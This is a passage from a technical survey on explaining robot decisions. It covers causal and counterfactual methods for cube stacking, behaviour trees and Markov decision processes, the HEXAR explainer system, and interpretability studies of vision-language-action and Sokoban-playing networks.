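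Robots complicate the question because they make a sequence of decisions in pursuit of goals, and each decision changes the situation for the next, whereas a classifier turns one input into one output. When something goes wrong, the cause may lie in perception, in planning or in the environment. If a robot doesn't bring somebody's coffee, its camera may have missed the person who could have handed over the cup, its plan may have left out the trip to the kitchen, or a chair may have blocked the door. Contribution scores for the robot's last motor command would hardly help anyone distinguish these causes.

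Users seldom know which part of a robot to ask about. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, point out that people tend to ask why the robot didn't go to the kitchen, rather than why its pose estimation failed. Tatsuya Sakai and Takayuki Nagai divide questions to robots into what, how and why. In the coffee example, the current task answers "what" and the list of planned steps answers "how", but a "why" question may be about a decision ("Why did you turn left?") or an outcome ("Why did the cup fall?"). These need different causal models, because the outcome of a robot's decision also depends on physics and chance.

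### A cube that fell off

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, explain outcomes. In their main example, a robot tries to place one cube on top of another and the cube falls. The method has five steps:

1. Simulate the task many times with random settings. For the cubes, the simulator varied the sideways offset, the offset to the front or back, the drop height and both colours, and recorded 20,000 results.
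2. Divide each measurement into intervals and use statistical tests to find out which variables affect success. The result is a causal graph.
3. Estimate the probability of success for every combination of intervals.
4. After a real failure, start from the state in which it happened and search outwards, first through states one change away, then two changes away, and so on. Stop at the first state with a predicted success above 80%.
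5. Report the difference between the two states as the explanation.

The graph had arrows to success from both offsets and the drop height, but none from the colours. Since the simulator chose these settings at random, a link between a setting and success can't come from a hidden common cause.

In one example, the upper cube was 1.5 centimetres off to the side and the robot dropped it from 5 centimetres. The model predicted a 58% chance of success. Dropping it from the next lower interval, between 3.2 and 4.5 centimetres, raised the chance to 91%, so the explanation was that the robot had stacked the cube too high. Centring the cube would also have raised the chance enough. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro acknowledge that which explanation the software finds first depends on the order in which it tries the variables. A user who hears only "too high" won't learn that the offset also mattered.

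Another problem is that a drop with a 58% predicted chance of success should succeed more often than it fails, so something the variables don't record must have tipped this cube off. The search skips the abduction stage, which would infer those unseen conditions, and looks for a state in which cubes generally stay on. That state is a good guide for the next attempt but a weaker explanation of why this one failed. The explanation is much stronger when failure was nearly certain. For a cube dropped from 8 centimetres with an offset of 2 centimetres to the front, the predicted chance of success was about zero, and the software reported that the cube was both too high and too far forward.

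In a second task, the robot dropped a ball into a plate, a bowl or a glass. For a container 8 centimetres wide and 10 high, the model predicted a 19% chance of success. The nearest good state was a wider, lower container with a predicted 96% chance, which Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro interpret as using a bowl instead of a cup. The learning software found four links between the container's type, width, height and curvature but couldn't determine their direction, so the researchers set the directions by hand. The software may have been unable to determine them because the simulator scaled each container as a whole and never varied its width and height separately.

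Both models came entirely from simulation, so the researchers compared them with real attempts. Two different robots each stacked cubes 180 times, from 36 positions, and their results matched the model at 71% and 69%. For the ball, tested with one robot and three containers, the match was 72%. These figures compare predicted with observed probabilities of success and do not measure how many explanations were correct. The two robots' results matched each other more closely, at 85%, so the simulation probably accounts for much of the mismatch.

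The model's predictions differed most from real results for high drops. Real success declined at about 2 or 3.5 centimetres, lower than the model predicted. Dropping the cube from between 3.2 and 4.5 centimetres, as advised, might therefore not have prevented failure on a real table.

### Waiting instead of driving

A behaviour tree is a common way to program a robot's decisions. Its leaves either check a condition or carry out an action, and each returns a status of success, failure or running. Other nodes combine the leaves. A sequence node runs its children from left to right as long as each one succeeds. A fallback node runs its children in the same order until one succeeds or is still running.

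A delivery robot might have a fallback node with two children, "cross the lobby" and "wait". "Cross the lobby" is a sequence that checks whether the path is clear and then drives. If a person is within two metres, the check fails, so the sequence fails and the robot waits.

Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, turn such a tree into a causal model that a user can query:

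1. Create variables for each node that record whether it ran, what it reported and, for an action node, which action it chose.
2. Add arrows according to the tree's rules. For example, whether "drive" runs depends on the result of the check before it.
3. Add the surroundings. An engineer specifies which measurements each leaf reads, which it can change, and how the measurements affect one another. Each measurement gets a new variable whenever it may have changed, so the graph has no loops.
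4. Fill in the values that the robot recorded up to the moment in question.
5. Take a question of the form "Why A and not B?". Change one earlier variable at a time, rerun the model, and keep every change that produces B. If no single change does, try pairs, then larger combinations.

The search finds two answers to "Why didn't it drive?" The check failed, and the person was one metre away. The robot would have driven if the person had been at least two metres away. Changing the wetness of the floor makes no difference, so wetness doesn't appear in the answers. Each answer roughly meets Woodward's condition, and together they show how the person's distance led to the robot waiting.

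Love and colleagues give the example of a robot that leads memory exercises. A caregiver might ask why it ended a task instead of repeating the sequence of symbols for the user. The robot ended the task because the user's frustration was 0.8, and it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. The caregiver can then ask why the frustration was 0.8 and trace the causes back through earlier moments.

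An earlier method for behaviour trees answers "Why are you doing this?" by naming a node higher up in the tree. The delivery robot would say that it is driving to cross the lobby. This answer gives the action's purpose, which the programmers put into the tree when they grouped the actions and chose the names. The causal search treats the same fact as one cause among others, since "drive" would not have run if "cross the lobby" hadn't. The earlier method can't explain why the robot didn't drive, because an action that never ran isn't in the list of what the robot is doing.

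To test their method, Love and colleagues changed one starting condition, compared the robot's behaviour with that in the original run, and asked the method about the first difference. The method passed if the changed condition was among its answers. It passed in all 687 cases with randomly generated trees and all 196 with the simulated memory exercise. The exercise needed a causal model with 177 variables and 406 arrows, and the answers took half a second on average.

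The perfect score mostly confirms that the software works as designed, provided that its model of the surroundings is right. The test changes a single condition, and the search tries single changes to everything that could have affected the result, including undoing the test's change. The search also uses the same functions that control the simulated robot. In the memory exercise, the model of the surroundings matched the simulator's rules.

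Two language models received the same information as text and did much worse. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, found the changed condition in 6% or 20% of cases, depending on the prompt. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 found it in 45% or 53%. With the shorter prompt, 188 of Phi-4's 190 explanations involved variables that didn't exist. That prompt put the language models at a disadvantage, because it called for one reason while the causal search could return as many as 37. Both models are also small by current standards, and Love and colleagues concede that splitting the work among several language-model agents might improve the results.

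A list of 37 reasons is too long, although the average in the memory exercise was about 10. All of the reasons were correct in the model, but a caregiver would need a shorter list. Love and colleagues suggest filters, such as preferring likely alternatives or those a person could bring about. The method also requires every function in the tree to be deterministic, and real grippers and sensors are not.

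### Turning left at a junction

The behaviour tree shows that the robot waits when somebody is near, but not what it would gain or lose by driving. A Markov decision process makes these gains and losses explicit. It consists of possible states, possible actions, the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for that step. The value of a state is the total reward that the robot can expect from there if it always acts in the best way:

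$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The robot's policy is to choose the action with the highest sum of discounted rewards.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) represents this calculation as two structural causal models. In the first, the software keeps the policy fixed and changes parts of the robot's state, such as its location, to find causes in the robot's situation. In the second, it keeps the state fixed, changes rewards, probabilities or values, and recalculates the action to find causes in the robot's goals and its model of the world.

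The software also has to deal with causes that back each other up. Suppose a robot brakes if the floor is wet or a person is near, and both are true. Changing either fact alone makes no difference, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither is a cause. Following Halpern and Pearl, Nashed and colleagues allow the software to change other variables too, as long as those changes alone wouldn't alter the action. Drying the floor leaves the robot braking, and then removing the person stops it, so the person is a cause. Her responsibility is

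$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+|W|}$$

where $|W|$ is the number of other variables that had to change. Here it is 1/2, and the wet floor gets 1/2 as well. If either fact had been decisive alone, its responsibility would have been 1. The algorithm, called MeanRESP, also averages over the values that each variable could have taken.

In one version of an example from the paper, a robot at a junction can turn left, which leads to one of two goals, each worth 80, or right, which leads to a goal worth 70 in 99% of cases and to one worth 100 in the other 1%. Turning right is therefore worth 70.3 on average (leaving out the small cost of each step), and the robot turns left. The probability on the right is a cause of this choice, with a responsibility of 0.66. If the chance of reaching the better goal were above one third, turning right would be worth more than 80, and about two-thirds of all possible probabilities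 are above that threshold. The probabilities on the left are not a cause, because both goals there are worth the same.

In another version, the four goals are worth 80, −50, −40 and 100. The robot turns left again, and the explanation depends on which variables the software may change.

| Variables the software may change | Reported causes of turning left |
|---|---|
| Rewards | The −40 for goal 3 (0.55) and the 80 for goal 1 (0.30) |
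| Probabilities | Where a right turn leads (0.66) and where a left turn leads (0.56) |
| Values of future states | The paths to goal 1 |

The bottom row is the closest to a purpose. Turning left is more likely to lead to goal 2 than to goal 1, but goal 1 contributes most to the value of that turn, so someone who only watched where the robot usually ended up would get its purpose wrong.

The rewards row depends on the range of rewards the researchers allowed. Goal 4 is already worth the maximum, 100, so no permitted change could make it more attractive, and the software didn't report it as a cause. With a much wider range, the software could have reported it as one.

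When Nashed and colleagues raised the reward for a repair from −1 to 2, the reward for goal 1 stopped being a cause of the robot's behavior. The robot could now collect the repair reward repeatedly, so it would never visit goal 1. The designers presumably wanted a robot that reaches goals and repairs itself on the way, but the explanation showed that they had rewarded repeated repairs instead. Scores for the robot's location and remaining running time would not have shown this so directly.

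For decisions over a limited number of steps, these models follow the calculation that produced the action, so a correct search can't attribute the action to something the calculation ignored. The calculation may still be wrong about the world. If right turns actually led to the better goal half the time, the explanation "because right turns almost never lead there" would be correct about the robot's decision but would misinform the user about the building.

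Nashed and colleagues also stress that their method cannot explain why an action with an uncertain result turned out as it did. For example, it can explain why the robot turned left, but not why it then slid into the wrong corridor. Explaining the slide would require a model of physical outcomes, like the one for the cubes.

An exact search quickly becomes impractical because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. A faster version tests a random sample of combinations. It never reports a false cause, because it has to find a change that alters the action. It may miss true causes, however, so a variable it doesn't report could still be one.

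Nashed and colleagues show that leaving out the division by $1+|W|$ when calculating responsibility gives an estimate of the Shapley value. The main difference from SHAP is therefore that the scores are assigned to rewards and probabilities, which are parts of the robot's reasoning and not just inputs to it.

### Safety gained and progress lost

Reward decomposition explains a decision by the goals that it serves. Designers often build a robot's reward from several parts, such as a bonus for progress and a penalty for collisions. Instead of adding these up at once, the software keeps a separate expected total for each part $c$:

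$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the delivery robot is approaching a pedestrian and has two options (the figures in this example are invented).

| Action | Progress | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Keep speed | 7 | −9 | −2 |
| Advantage of slowing down | −3 | +8 | +5 |

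If the penalty for a collision is 100, the −9 could stand for a 9% chance of one. Slowing down scores 5 higher because it gains 8 on collisions and loses 3 on progress. The user can now see that the robot slowed down to avoid a collision and gave up some progress to do so, which the 70% for "distance to person" could not show.

These numbers are still contribution scores that divide up the difference between two actions, as Shapley values divide up the difference between an output and an average. But the shares go to purposes instead of input features, and the chosen action is compared with an explicit foil, which is keeping speed. Computing the shares also doesn't require averaging over orderings, because the designers built the reward as a sum.

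These scores can also distinguish between robots that have the same response curve and Shapley value for distance. For the robot that slows down so that people can comfortably take a parcel, the table could show no difference on collisions, a gain of 8 on handing over parcels and the same loss of 3 on progress.

The split between goals leaves out distance, so it doesn't yet explain why that feature matters. An engineer can find out by recalculating the table with the person farther away. At five metres, the collision scores might be 0 for slowing down and −1 for keeping speed, with progress unchanged. Keeping speed then has the higher total, 6 to 4. Comparing the two tables shows that distance affects the decision through the risk of a collision, not through progress. The comparison gives both a rule and a purpose, which neither the response curve nor the first table does alone.

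An engineer can also ask how strongly the decision depends on a goal. If the collision penalty were halved and the robot's later behaviour stayed the same, the gain of 8 would shrink to 4, and slowing down would still be better by 1. The decision would change only if the penalty fell below 37.5% of its present size, where the gain on collisions is 3 and equals the loss on progress. Nashed and colleagues test this type of change to rewards. They classify an earlier method for agents with decomposed rewards, by Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019), as non-causal because it analyses the rewards without a formal causal model.

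The purposes in such a table are the designers' labels. If the "collision" penalty applies only when a bumper sensor registers a contact, the robot may be avoiding pressure on its bumper rather than harm to people, and it might pass dangerously close to someone without a penalty. The table also doesn't explain why the designers set the penalty at 100. If they reward only one overall result, such as an on-time delivery, the reward has no separate parts to list.

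### Five programs with five explainers

A complete robot usually combines several of these kinds of software. Love, Gebellí and colleagues argue that each part should have its own explainer and that a selector should choose among the explainers. They built such a system, HEXAR, for TIAGo, a wheeled home robot.

| Part of the robot | How HEXAR explains it |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the request, the plan and the status of each step |
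| Navigation | A language model reads the filtered driving logs |
| Asking people for help | A causal model, adapted from the method for behaviour trees |
| Recommending a pizza | LIME finds the ingredient that counted most |
| Speech | A fixed sentence reports that the robot ran out of time to finish speaking |

When a user asks a question, the selector first checks whether the plan was invalid or any step failed. If so, it calls the explainer for that part. Otherwise, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

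The researchers set up 20 situations, mostly by changing the robot's settings or surroundings, and injected faulty plans by hand. In one situation, obstacles blocked the robot's way. In another, the person it asked for help refused, and in a third it was still plugged into its charger. Each situation had three versions of the task and three questions, ranging from "What happened?" to questions about the specific problem, for a total of 180 variations.

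The evaluation compared HEXAR with two alternatives. One gave all the logs and settings to a single language model, and the other ran all five explainers and had a language model combine their answers. Every system used Phi-4. Three of the paper's authors judged the explanations without knowing which system had produced them. They counted an explanation as accurate if it named the root cause and contained nothing false.

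| System | Root cause named | Something false included | Accurate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| All explainers combined | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| One language model | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

The combined system found the cause nearly as often as HEXAR but added many false statements. When the robot couldn't fetch a coffee because it was charging, HEXAR gave only that reason. The combined system gave it too, but added that the plan had wrongly skipped the kitchen. The researchers attribute most such errors to the planner's explainer, which reported problems in plans that had none. Much of HEXAR's advantage therefore came from leaving out irrelevant explainers.

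HEXAR's selector chose the correct explainer in 179 of 180 cases. In the other case, the robot's plan left out the trip to the living room. When asked why the robot hadn't gone there, HEXAR consulted the navigation explainer, which had no information about the trip because it was never planned.

The tests suited this design because each situation had one faulty part and the robot often reported which part had failed. Real failures can spread from one part to another. If a robot misjudges its own position, it may look for people in the wrong room, and the part that reports a failure is then not the part that caused it. Love, Gebellí and colleagues acknowledge that their explainers depended on each other only to a limited extent. The 180 variations also come from only 20 situations, so they are less varied than 180 separate situations would be. A stronger language model might also narrow the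 gap.

The single language model performed about as well as HEXAR at explaining simple parts of the robot, but clearly worse at explaining how the robot asks people for help. To ask for help, the robot finds a person, approaches, asks, and waits for confirmation. The causal model follows these stages and produces counterfactual explanations, such as that the robot didn't ask because the person was six metres away, but would have asked at three metres.

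LIME's explanation of a pizza recommendation, by contrast, might be that basil counted most towards recommending a margherita. A user can't tell from this whether the robot would have recommended something else without basil, or whether basil matters only when there is also mozzarella. The pizza recommender is a decision tree trained on a small set of recipes, so HEXAR could have reported the tree's explicit rules instead.

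The accuracy measure doesn't capture this difference, because an explanation counts as accurate if it names the right cause, whether or not it describes how the cause works. The pizza program also accounts for only one of the 20 situations, which amounts to nine explanations. HEXAR's results are evidence that it finds the right part of the robot and the right cause, but they provide little evidence of whether LIME's ranking explains a recommendation as well as a counterfactual explains a failed request for help.

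### Causes missing from the model or the log

HEXAR relies on what the robot's programs record. If a wheel slips and no program logs it, neither a language model nor a causal model can identify the slip as the reason for a late delivery. The explanation will then give a different reason or none. Love, Gebellí and colleagues therefore recommend continuously recording important events from sensors, motors and decision-making, including events nobody expects to need.

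All of these methods share this limit, because an explanation can only be as good as the causal model or logs behind it. Errors can come from missing variables or missing arrows. Suppose an engineer doesn't specify that driving drains the delivery robot's battery. If a user asks why the battery was low, the search won't test a different route, because the model has no path from driving to the battery. It may still return other correct causes, and the user couldn't tell from the answer that one was missing.

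People have to supply such links, as in the robot-arm study, but an engineer can test a suspected link. Running the robot over the same route once slowly and once fast, starting each time with a full battery, would show whether speed belongs in the model.

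## Reasons for actions in robots run by neural networks

A robot run by a neural network may have no plan or log to consult. The network turns camera pictures, distance readings and joint angles directly into motor commands, and its weights have no labels such as "check whether the path is clear". The robot arm that moved a lever worked this way, and standard and causal Shapley values differed on which of its sensors mattered most.

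### Scores for joints and laser readings

A robot arm has several motors, so a score for one output doesn't cover the whole movement. Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, studied networks that turn a camera picture and joint readings into a torque for each joint. They scored the inputs for each torque separately, then combined the scores, giving more weight to joints that move the hand further. Torques can be negative, so they used the absolute size of each torque to keep scores for different joints from cancelling out. The combined score therefore shows how strongly an input influences the movement, but not in which direction.

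Kim and Choi followed the scores over whole movements. In a simulated reaching task, position readings scored highest on average, followed by the picture. When a simulated arm opened a door, heat maps of the pictures showed the highest scores at points with no obvious connection to the task, yet the arm succeeded. Kim and Choi conclude that a network can succeed without relying on the parts of a picture that a person would use. But the high scores are also consistent with another explanation: a fixed point in the background might help the network work out where the arm is, much as the vibration reading helped to correct a distance reading.

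Gradient scores can show the direction of an effect. In *Immersive Explainability*, De Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) used them to explain a simulated robot that drives around furniture. Its network receives the shortest laser distance in each of 15 directions and the position of the goal, and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. A positive score for a laser direction means the robot would speed up if there were slightly more space there, and a negative score means it would speed up if there were slightly less. Most scores were positive or close to zero, as expected of a robot that slows down near obstacles.

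The sign gives a small part of the rule for forward speed. It doesn't cover turning, so a chair could score zero while the robot steers around it at constant speed. It also doesn't show what kind of object the network treated the obstacle as. This network receives only distances, so a pillar and a pedestrian of the same shape in the same place would produce identical inputs. The display outlines whole objects only because the simulator records which object each laser ray hit.

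The display also drops the scores' signs and rescales them at each moment so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 then look the same as scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The outlines helped 24 participants rank five objects by importance, but did not significantly change their trust in the robot. Because the correct ranking came from the scores, the ranking result shows that people could read the outlines, but not whether they understood why the robot slowed down.

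### Concepts for continuous actions

Been Kim and colleagues designed concept activation vectors for classifiers, whose outputs are categories such as "person". A robot's outputs are often continuous numbers, such as how far to move the hand. Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*, adapted the method to such outputs. Their version, BaTCAVe, links two kinds of concept:

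- An action concept is a set of conditions on the robot's actions. "Move right and down with the gripper open" could be $(\dot{x} > 0) \wedge (\dot{z} < 0) \wedge (d > 0.5)$, where $d$ is the gripper's opening.
- An input concept is a collection of example inputs, such as pictures of dark objects.

As in the original method, a linear classifier that separates the concept's examples from other inputs supplies the concept's direction. Many boundaries may fit the examples about equally well, so BaTCAVe estimates a probability distribution over directions and draws $R$ of them. The score is the share of cases in which a small step along a drawn direction would raise the output:

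$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{nR}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\nabla h\bigl(a(x_k)\bigr)\cdot v_r > 0\bigr]$$

Here $x_k$ is one of $n$ test inputs, $a(x_k)$ is its activations at the chosen layer, $v_r$ is a drawn direction, and $h$ is the rest of the network, limited to the action concept. For example, with ten test inputs and four directions, if the derivative is positive in 30 of the 40 cases, the score is 0.75.

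Sagar and colleagues then check whether the score is trustworthy. It isn't if the classifier can't tell the concept's examples from the others. If the classifier is accurate but the drawn directions give very different results, several explanations are possible. They call an explanation highly trustworthy only when the classifier is accurate and the directions give similar results.

Most of the uncertainties reported for the simulated arm add little to the scores, because they are close to values that can be calculated from the scores alone. When the arm lifted a cube, the readings about the cube scored 0.98 ± 0.10 for upward movement, and the orientation of the hand scored 0.42 ± 0.49. Any yes-or-no result that is positive 42% of the time has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.42 \times 0.58} = 0.49$.

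The method did better with JetBot, a small wheeled robot. Sagar and colleagues trained its network to avoid an orange box, using 175 pictures with an obstacle and 175 without. They described the training to 20 engineering students, many of whom guessed that the network had learned to recognise orange. BaTCAVe gave darkness a higher score than orange. The researchers then gradually changed the brightness of the box in the pictures, and the network's confidence changed with it. This test is stronger evidence than the score because it shows how changing the input affects the output.

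Retraining only the last layer made orange count for more. Networks trained on a variety of obstacles didn't separate dark from light at all, so the reliance on darkness probably came from training with a single box. These results tell an engineer what rule the network follows, where it probably came from and how it might be fixed. But BaTCAVe would not have revealed the reliance on darkness if nobody had thought to test for it.

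### Changing a movement from inside

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it on recorded robot movements. OpenVLA outputs each movement as a series of tokens, as a language model does with words. $\pi_{0.5}$ has a vision-language part and a separate "action expert" that generates the movements.

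Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed robot movements by controlling individual neurons. The output of an MLP layer is a sum, $\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$, where $f_i(x)$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is the vector that the neuron contributes. The researchers found the words that each $w_i$ makes most likely, selected neurons associated with words such as "slow" or "fast", and held those neurons' activity at a fixed value.

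In ten long simulated tasks, the "fast" neurons made OpenVLA move the hand 28% further on average than the "slow" ones did. Another experiment tested $\pi_0$-FAST, a relative of $\pi_{0.5}$, on a real arm. The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths as the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, but the "high" neurons changed the path little. Likewise, the "slow" neurons reduced the commanded movements, but the "fast" neurons hardly changed them. In the speed test, however, the arm carried out only the normal commands, and the steered network's commands were only recorded at each step. The test therefore doesn't show how a whole movement would go if the robot followed the steered commands.

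In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used software to find key points in the path of a robot's hand, such as a grasp or a release, and to group similar ones into events. They then ranked internal features from sparse autoencoders by how sharply each feature's activity changed at these events. They switched off the top features one at a time and measured how often the simulated robot still completed its task. They ran these tests in closed loop, so the robot acted on the changed commands and the next camera picture showed the result.

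| Where they switched off one feature | Normal success | Ranked by events | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, vision-language part (four layers) | about 97% | 94.2–96.0% | 95.8–96.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, action expert (four layers) | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, the timing of a feature's activity helped predict its importance. Removing features chosen only by their average activity lowered success by less than 5 points. In the action expert, nearly every highly active feature was indispensable, so ranking features by their activity around grasping or releasing revealed nothing specific to those events. Features chosen for one task also mattered about as much for others.

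Smaller changes were more revealing than switching features off. Increasing one feature in the action expert by half made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher, and it still completed all 20 trials. But a feature the researchers picked at random also raised the lift by 6.1 centimetres, and the robot succeeded in all 30 trials. On a real arm told to approach red or yellow chips, suppressing features moved the hand farther from the right chips, but the researchers could not reliably control which colour it approached. They acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

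### Steering and explaining

Pressing a delivery robot's emergency button shows that the button can stop the robot, but doesn't explain why the robot slowed for a pedestrian a minute earlier, when nobody was touching the button.

Increasing the activity of a "slow" neuron makes the arm move more slowly, so the neuron can affect speed. To explain why the arm was slow on a particular occasion, a researcher would also have to show that the neuron was active at the time, that something in the scene or the instruction had activated it, and that the arm would have moved faster without it. Häon and colleagues show only that neurons can affect movement, while Jin and colleagues also show that some features are necessary for success. Neither study traces a particular movement back to its cause. In the bowl example, a feature picked at random changed the height of the lift about as well as a ranked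 one, which is a reason for caution when inferring causes from such effects.

### Replaying one task during another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, come closer to an explanation by asking what the activations represent. They recorded the activations of two late layers of the action expert in $\pi_{0.5}$ while the simulated robot did one task. They then gave the robot a different scene and instruction, and copied the recorded activations into the same layers at every step. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the robot's movements resembled those for the recorded task more than those for the requested one. The robot completed the requested task in 2.6% of episodes.

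Results differed in other models. The recorded task won in 57.0% of cases with GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% with SmolVLA. SmolVLA's figure was 78.6% when the researchers copied activations into its action expert and 25.6% when they copied them into its vision-language part.

On a real arm, the researchers recorded $\pi_{0.5}$ putting a soft toy into a bowl and stacking two blocks, then replayed each recording during the other task. The arm switched to the recorded task in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It switched in none of the 49 trials without replay and in one of the 48 trials with random changes of the same size. The researchers then moved the object used in the recording by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm reached for the object's old position and grasped either nothing or whichever block was there.

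Grant and colleagues conclude that the network replays a movement tied to fixed coordinates. The experiment shows that these layers carry a position and not just "the soft toy", but it doesn't show that the network memorised that position in training. A network that located the toy afresh in every picture would also have to pass its position on to the motors, so copying an old position into those layers would still send the arm to the old place. Without copying, the arm did reach for the moved object.

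Better evidence of memorised movements comes from tests that move objects instead of editing activations. Grant and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2025), who found that small shifts in object position reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ to zero on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. The success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ was 38% at best.

A robot that picks up a cup after somebody asks for it may not have done so because of the request. When Grant and colleagues told $\pi_{0.5}$ not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 trials. With no instruction, though, its success fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene made the goal fairly clear, and from 92.6% to 5.8% where it didn't. In all five language-capable models, a linear probe could identify the type of instruction from the activations with over 99% accuracy, so the instruction was present inside the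 network even when it had little influence on the action.

### What to reach for, and where

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) changes the unit of explanation. A sparse autoencoder gives each internal feature one number. But the position of a hand varies in three dimensions, so the autoencoder has to divide it among several features. A block-sparse featurizer gives each feature a short list of numbers instead:

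$$\hat{x} = \sum_g z_g D_g$$

Here $z_g$ is the list for feature $g$, often three numbers long, and $D_g$ turns it into activations. All the numbers in a list switch on or off together.

The researchers placed two objects at opposite ends of a table, asked the robot for one, and edited features until its first predicted movements aimed at the other. They found edits that did this at three places in the network. Each percentage is an edit's effect in new scenes divided by the effect of copying in the full activations from a run where the other object was the target.

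| Place of the edit | What it changes | Block features | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name in the instruction, layer 3 | Which object the robot looks for | 83.8% | 81.9% |
| Parts of the picture, layer 7 | Where the objects seem to be | 84.6% | 97.3% |
| Token from which the action is read, layer 23 | The target position | 99.7% | 98.2% |

Together these results suggest that the network uses the object's name to locate it in the picture, then uses that location to set a target for the hand. To test this, a researcher could edit the name and check whether the target changes, then edit the name while holding the target fixed and check whether the reach stays the same. The second check is the same test as holding the proximity alarm off while the person's distance changes.

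Only the edit to the name was tested in closed loop. The robot had to put one object in a basket while the edit redirected it to another, with the objects and the basket in new positions each time. With block features, it picked the new target in all 60 trials and finished the task in 93.3% of them, compared with 75.0% for the sparse autoencoder. Because the positions varied, a replayed movement could hardly have produced this result. The edit evidently changed the robot's target, and the rest of the network located it.

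The same research also traced a behaviour to the training data. One feature in $\pi_{0.5}$ was active when a robot recovered from a missed grasp. The researchers used it to find similar moments in the training recordings, then trained a new version that learned nothing from the actions around those moments, which made up 1.38% of all actions. They then closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The average rose from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds in the results table, but from 1.9 to 14.3 in the text. Leaving out random moments instead gave 4.3 seconds in the table. The version trained without the recovery actions still succeeded in every ordinary trial. So the robot reopens its gripper promptly at least partly because its training recordings contained recoveries, which a score for a camera picture could not show.

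### A plan inside a game-playing network

The clearest case of a traced decision comes from Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planning program.

They trained linear probes to predict, from the network's activations, which side the player will next enter each square from and which direction the player will next push a box off it, if either happens. The predictions form a map of arrows that shows the intended route of the player and each box, many moves ahead. As the network computed, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when they turned out not to work. The plan improved when the network had extra time before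 its first move.

To check whether the network uses this plan, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the plan. They used the directions found by the probes to erase the arrows on the short route and add arrows on the long one. The network then usually took the long route.

This goes beyond steering because the same internal arrows predicted the network's moves before anyone changed the arrows. If someone asks why the player walked left instead of pushing the nearest box, a researcher can point to the route the network had already worked out and test the answer by altering that route. The explanation is still incomplete because the researchers chose the two questions themselves, and the arrows show which plan the network follows more clearly than how it compares plans.

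### From the grid to the arm

A Sokoban player has four possible moves, so a probe for a square needs only five possible outputs, one for each direction and one for "never". A robot arm's movement consists of several continuous numbers, and researchers have no similar list of everything that a plan could contain. Small errors also matter more for an arm. OpenVLA represents each action with seven tokens, each with 256 possible values, and a slight change in the activations can select the wrong value.

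A robot's errors affect what it sees next. Jin and colleagues replaced the activations of some OpenVLA layers with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, which preserved over 99% of the variation in two of the layers. The success rate still fell from 68% to almost zero. Typically the robot's commands shrank to almost nothing, so the arm stayed still, the next picture looked the same and the next command was tiny as well. The fall in success therefore doesn't show that the lost variation contained the robot's knowledge of the task. Comparing single commands in the same scene removes the feedback between commands and pictures, but it can't show how the whole movement would turn out.

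Researchers also can't tell from a successful reach alone whether the network found the object or repeated a path memorised in training. In Sokoban, they can test the network on levels it has never seen, where a memorised sequence of moves would fail. With an arm, they can move the object and compare the new reach with the old one. The real arm in Grant and colleagues' study followed an object that had moved by 10 to 15 centimetres, so "because the camera showed it there" is a reasonable explanation of where that arm reached. For a simulated robot that misses when the object shifts slightly, "because the object was there in training" may be closer to the truth.

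## Explanations in words and what people learn from them

Researchers moved an object, watched where the robot arm went, and concluded that the arm went there "because the camera showed it there". Software can produce explanations like this much faster. A language model can turn a table of contribution scores into prose, or the model that made a decision can generate an explanation of it. But either explanation may have little to do with how the decision was made.

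### Reasons that the scores do not contain

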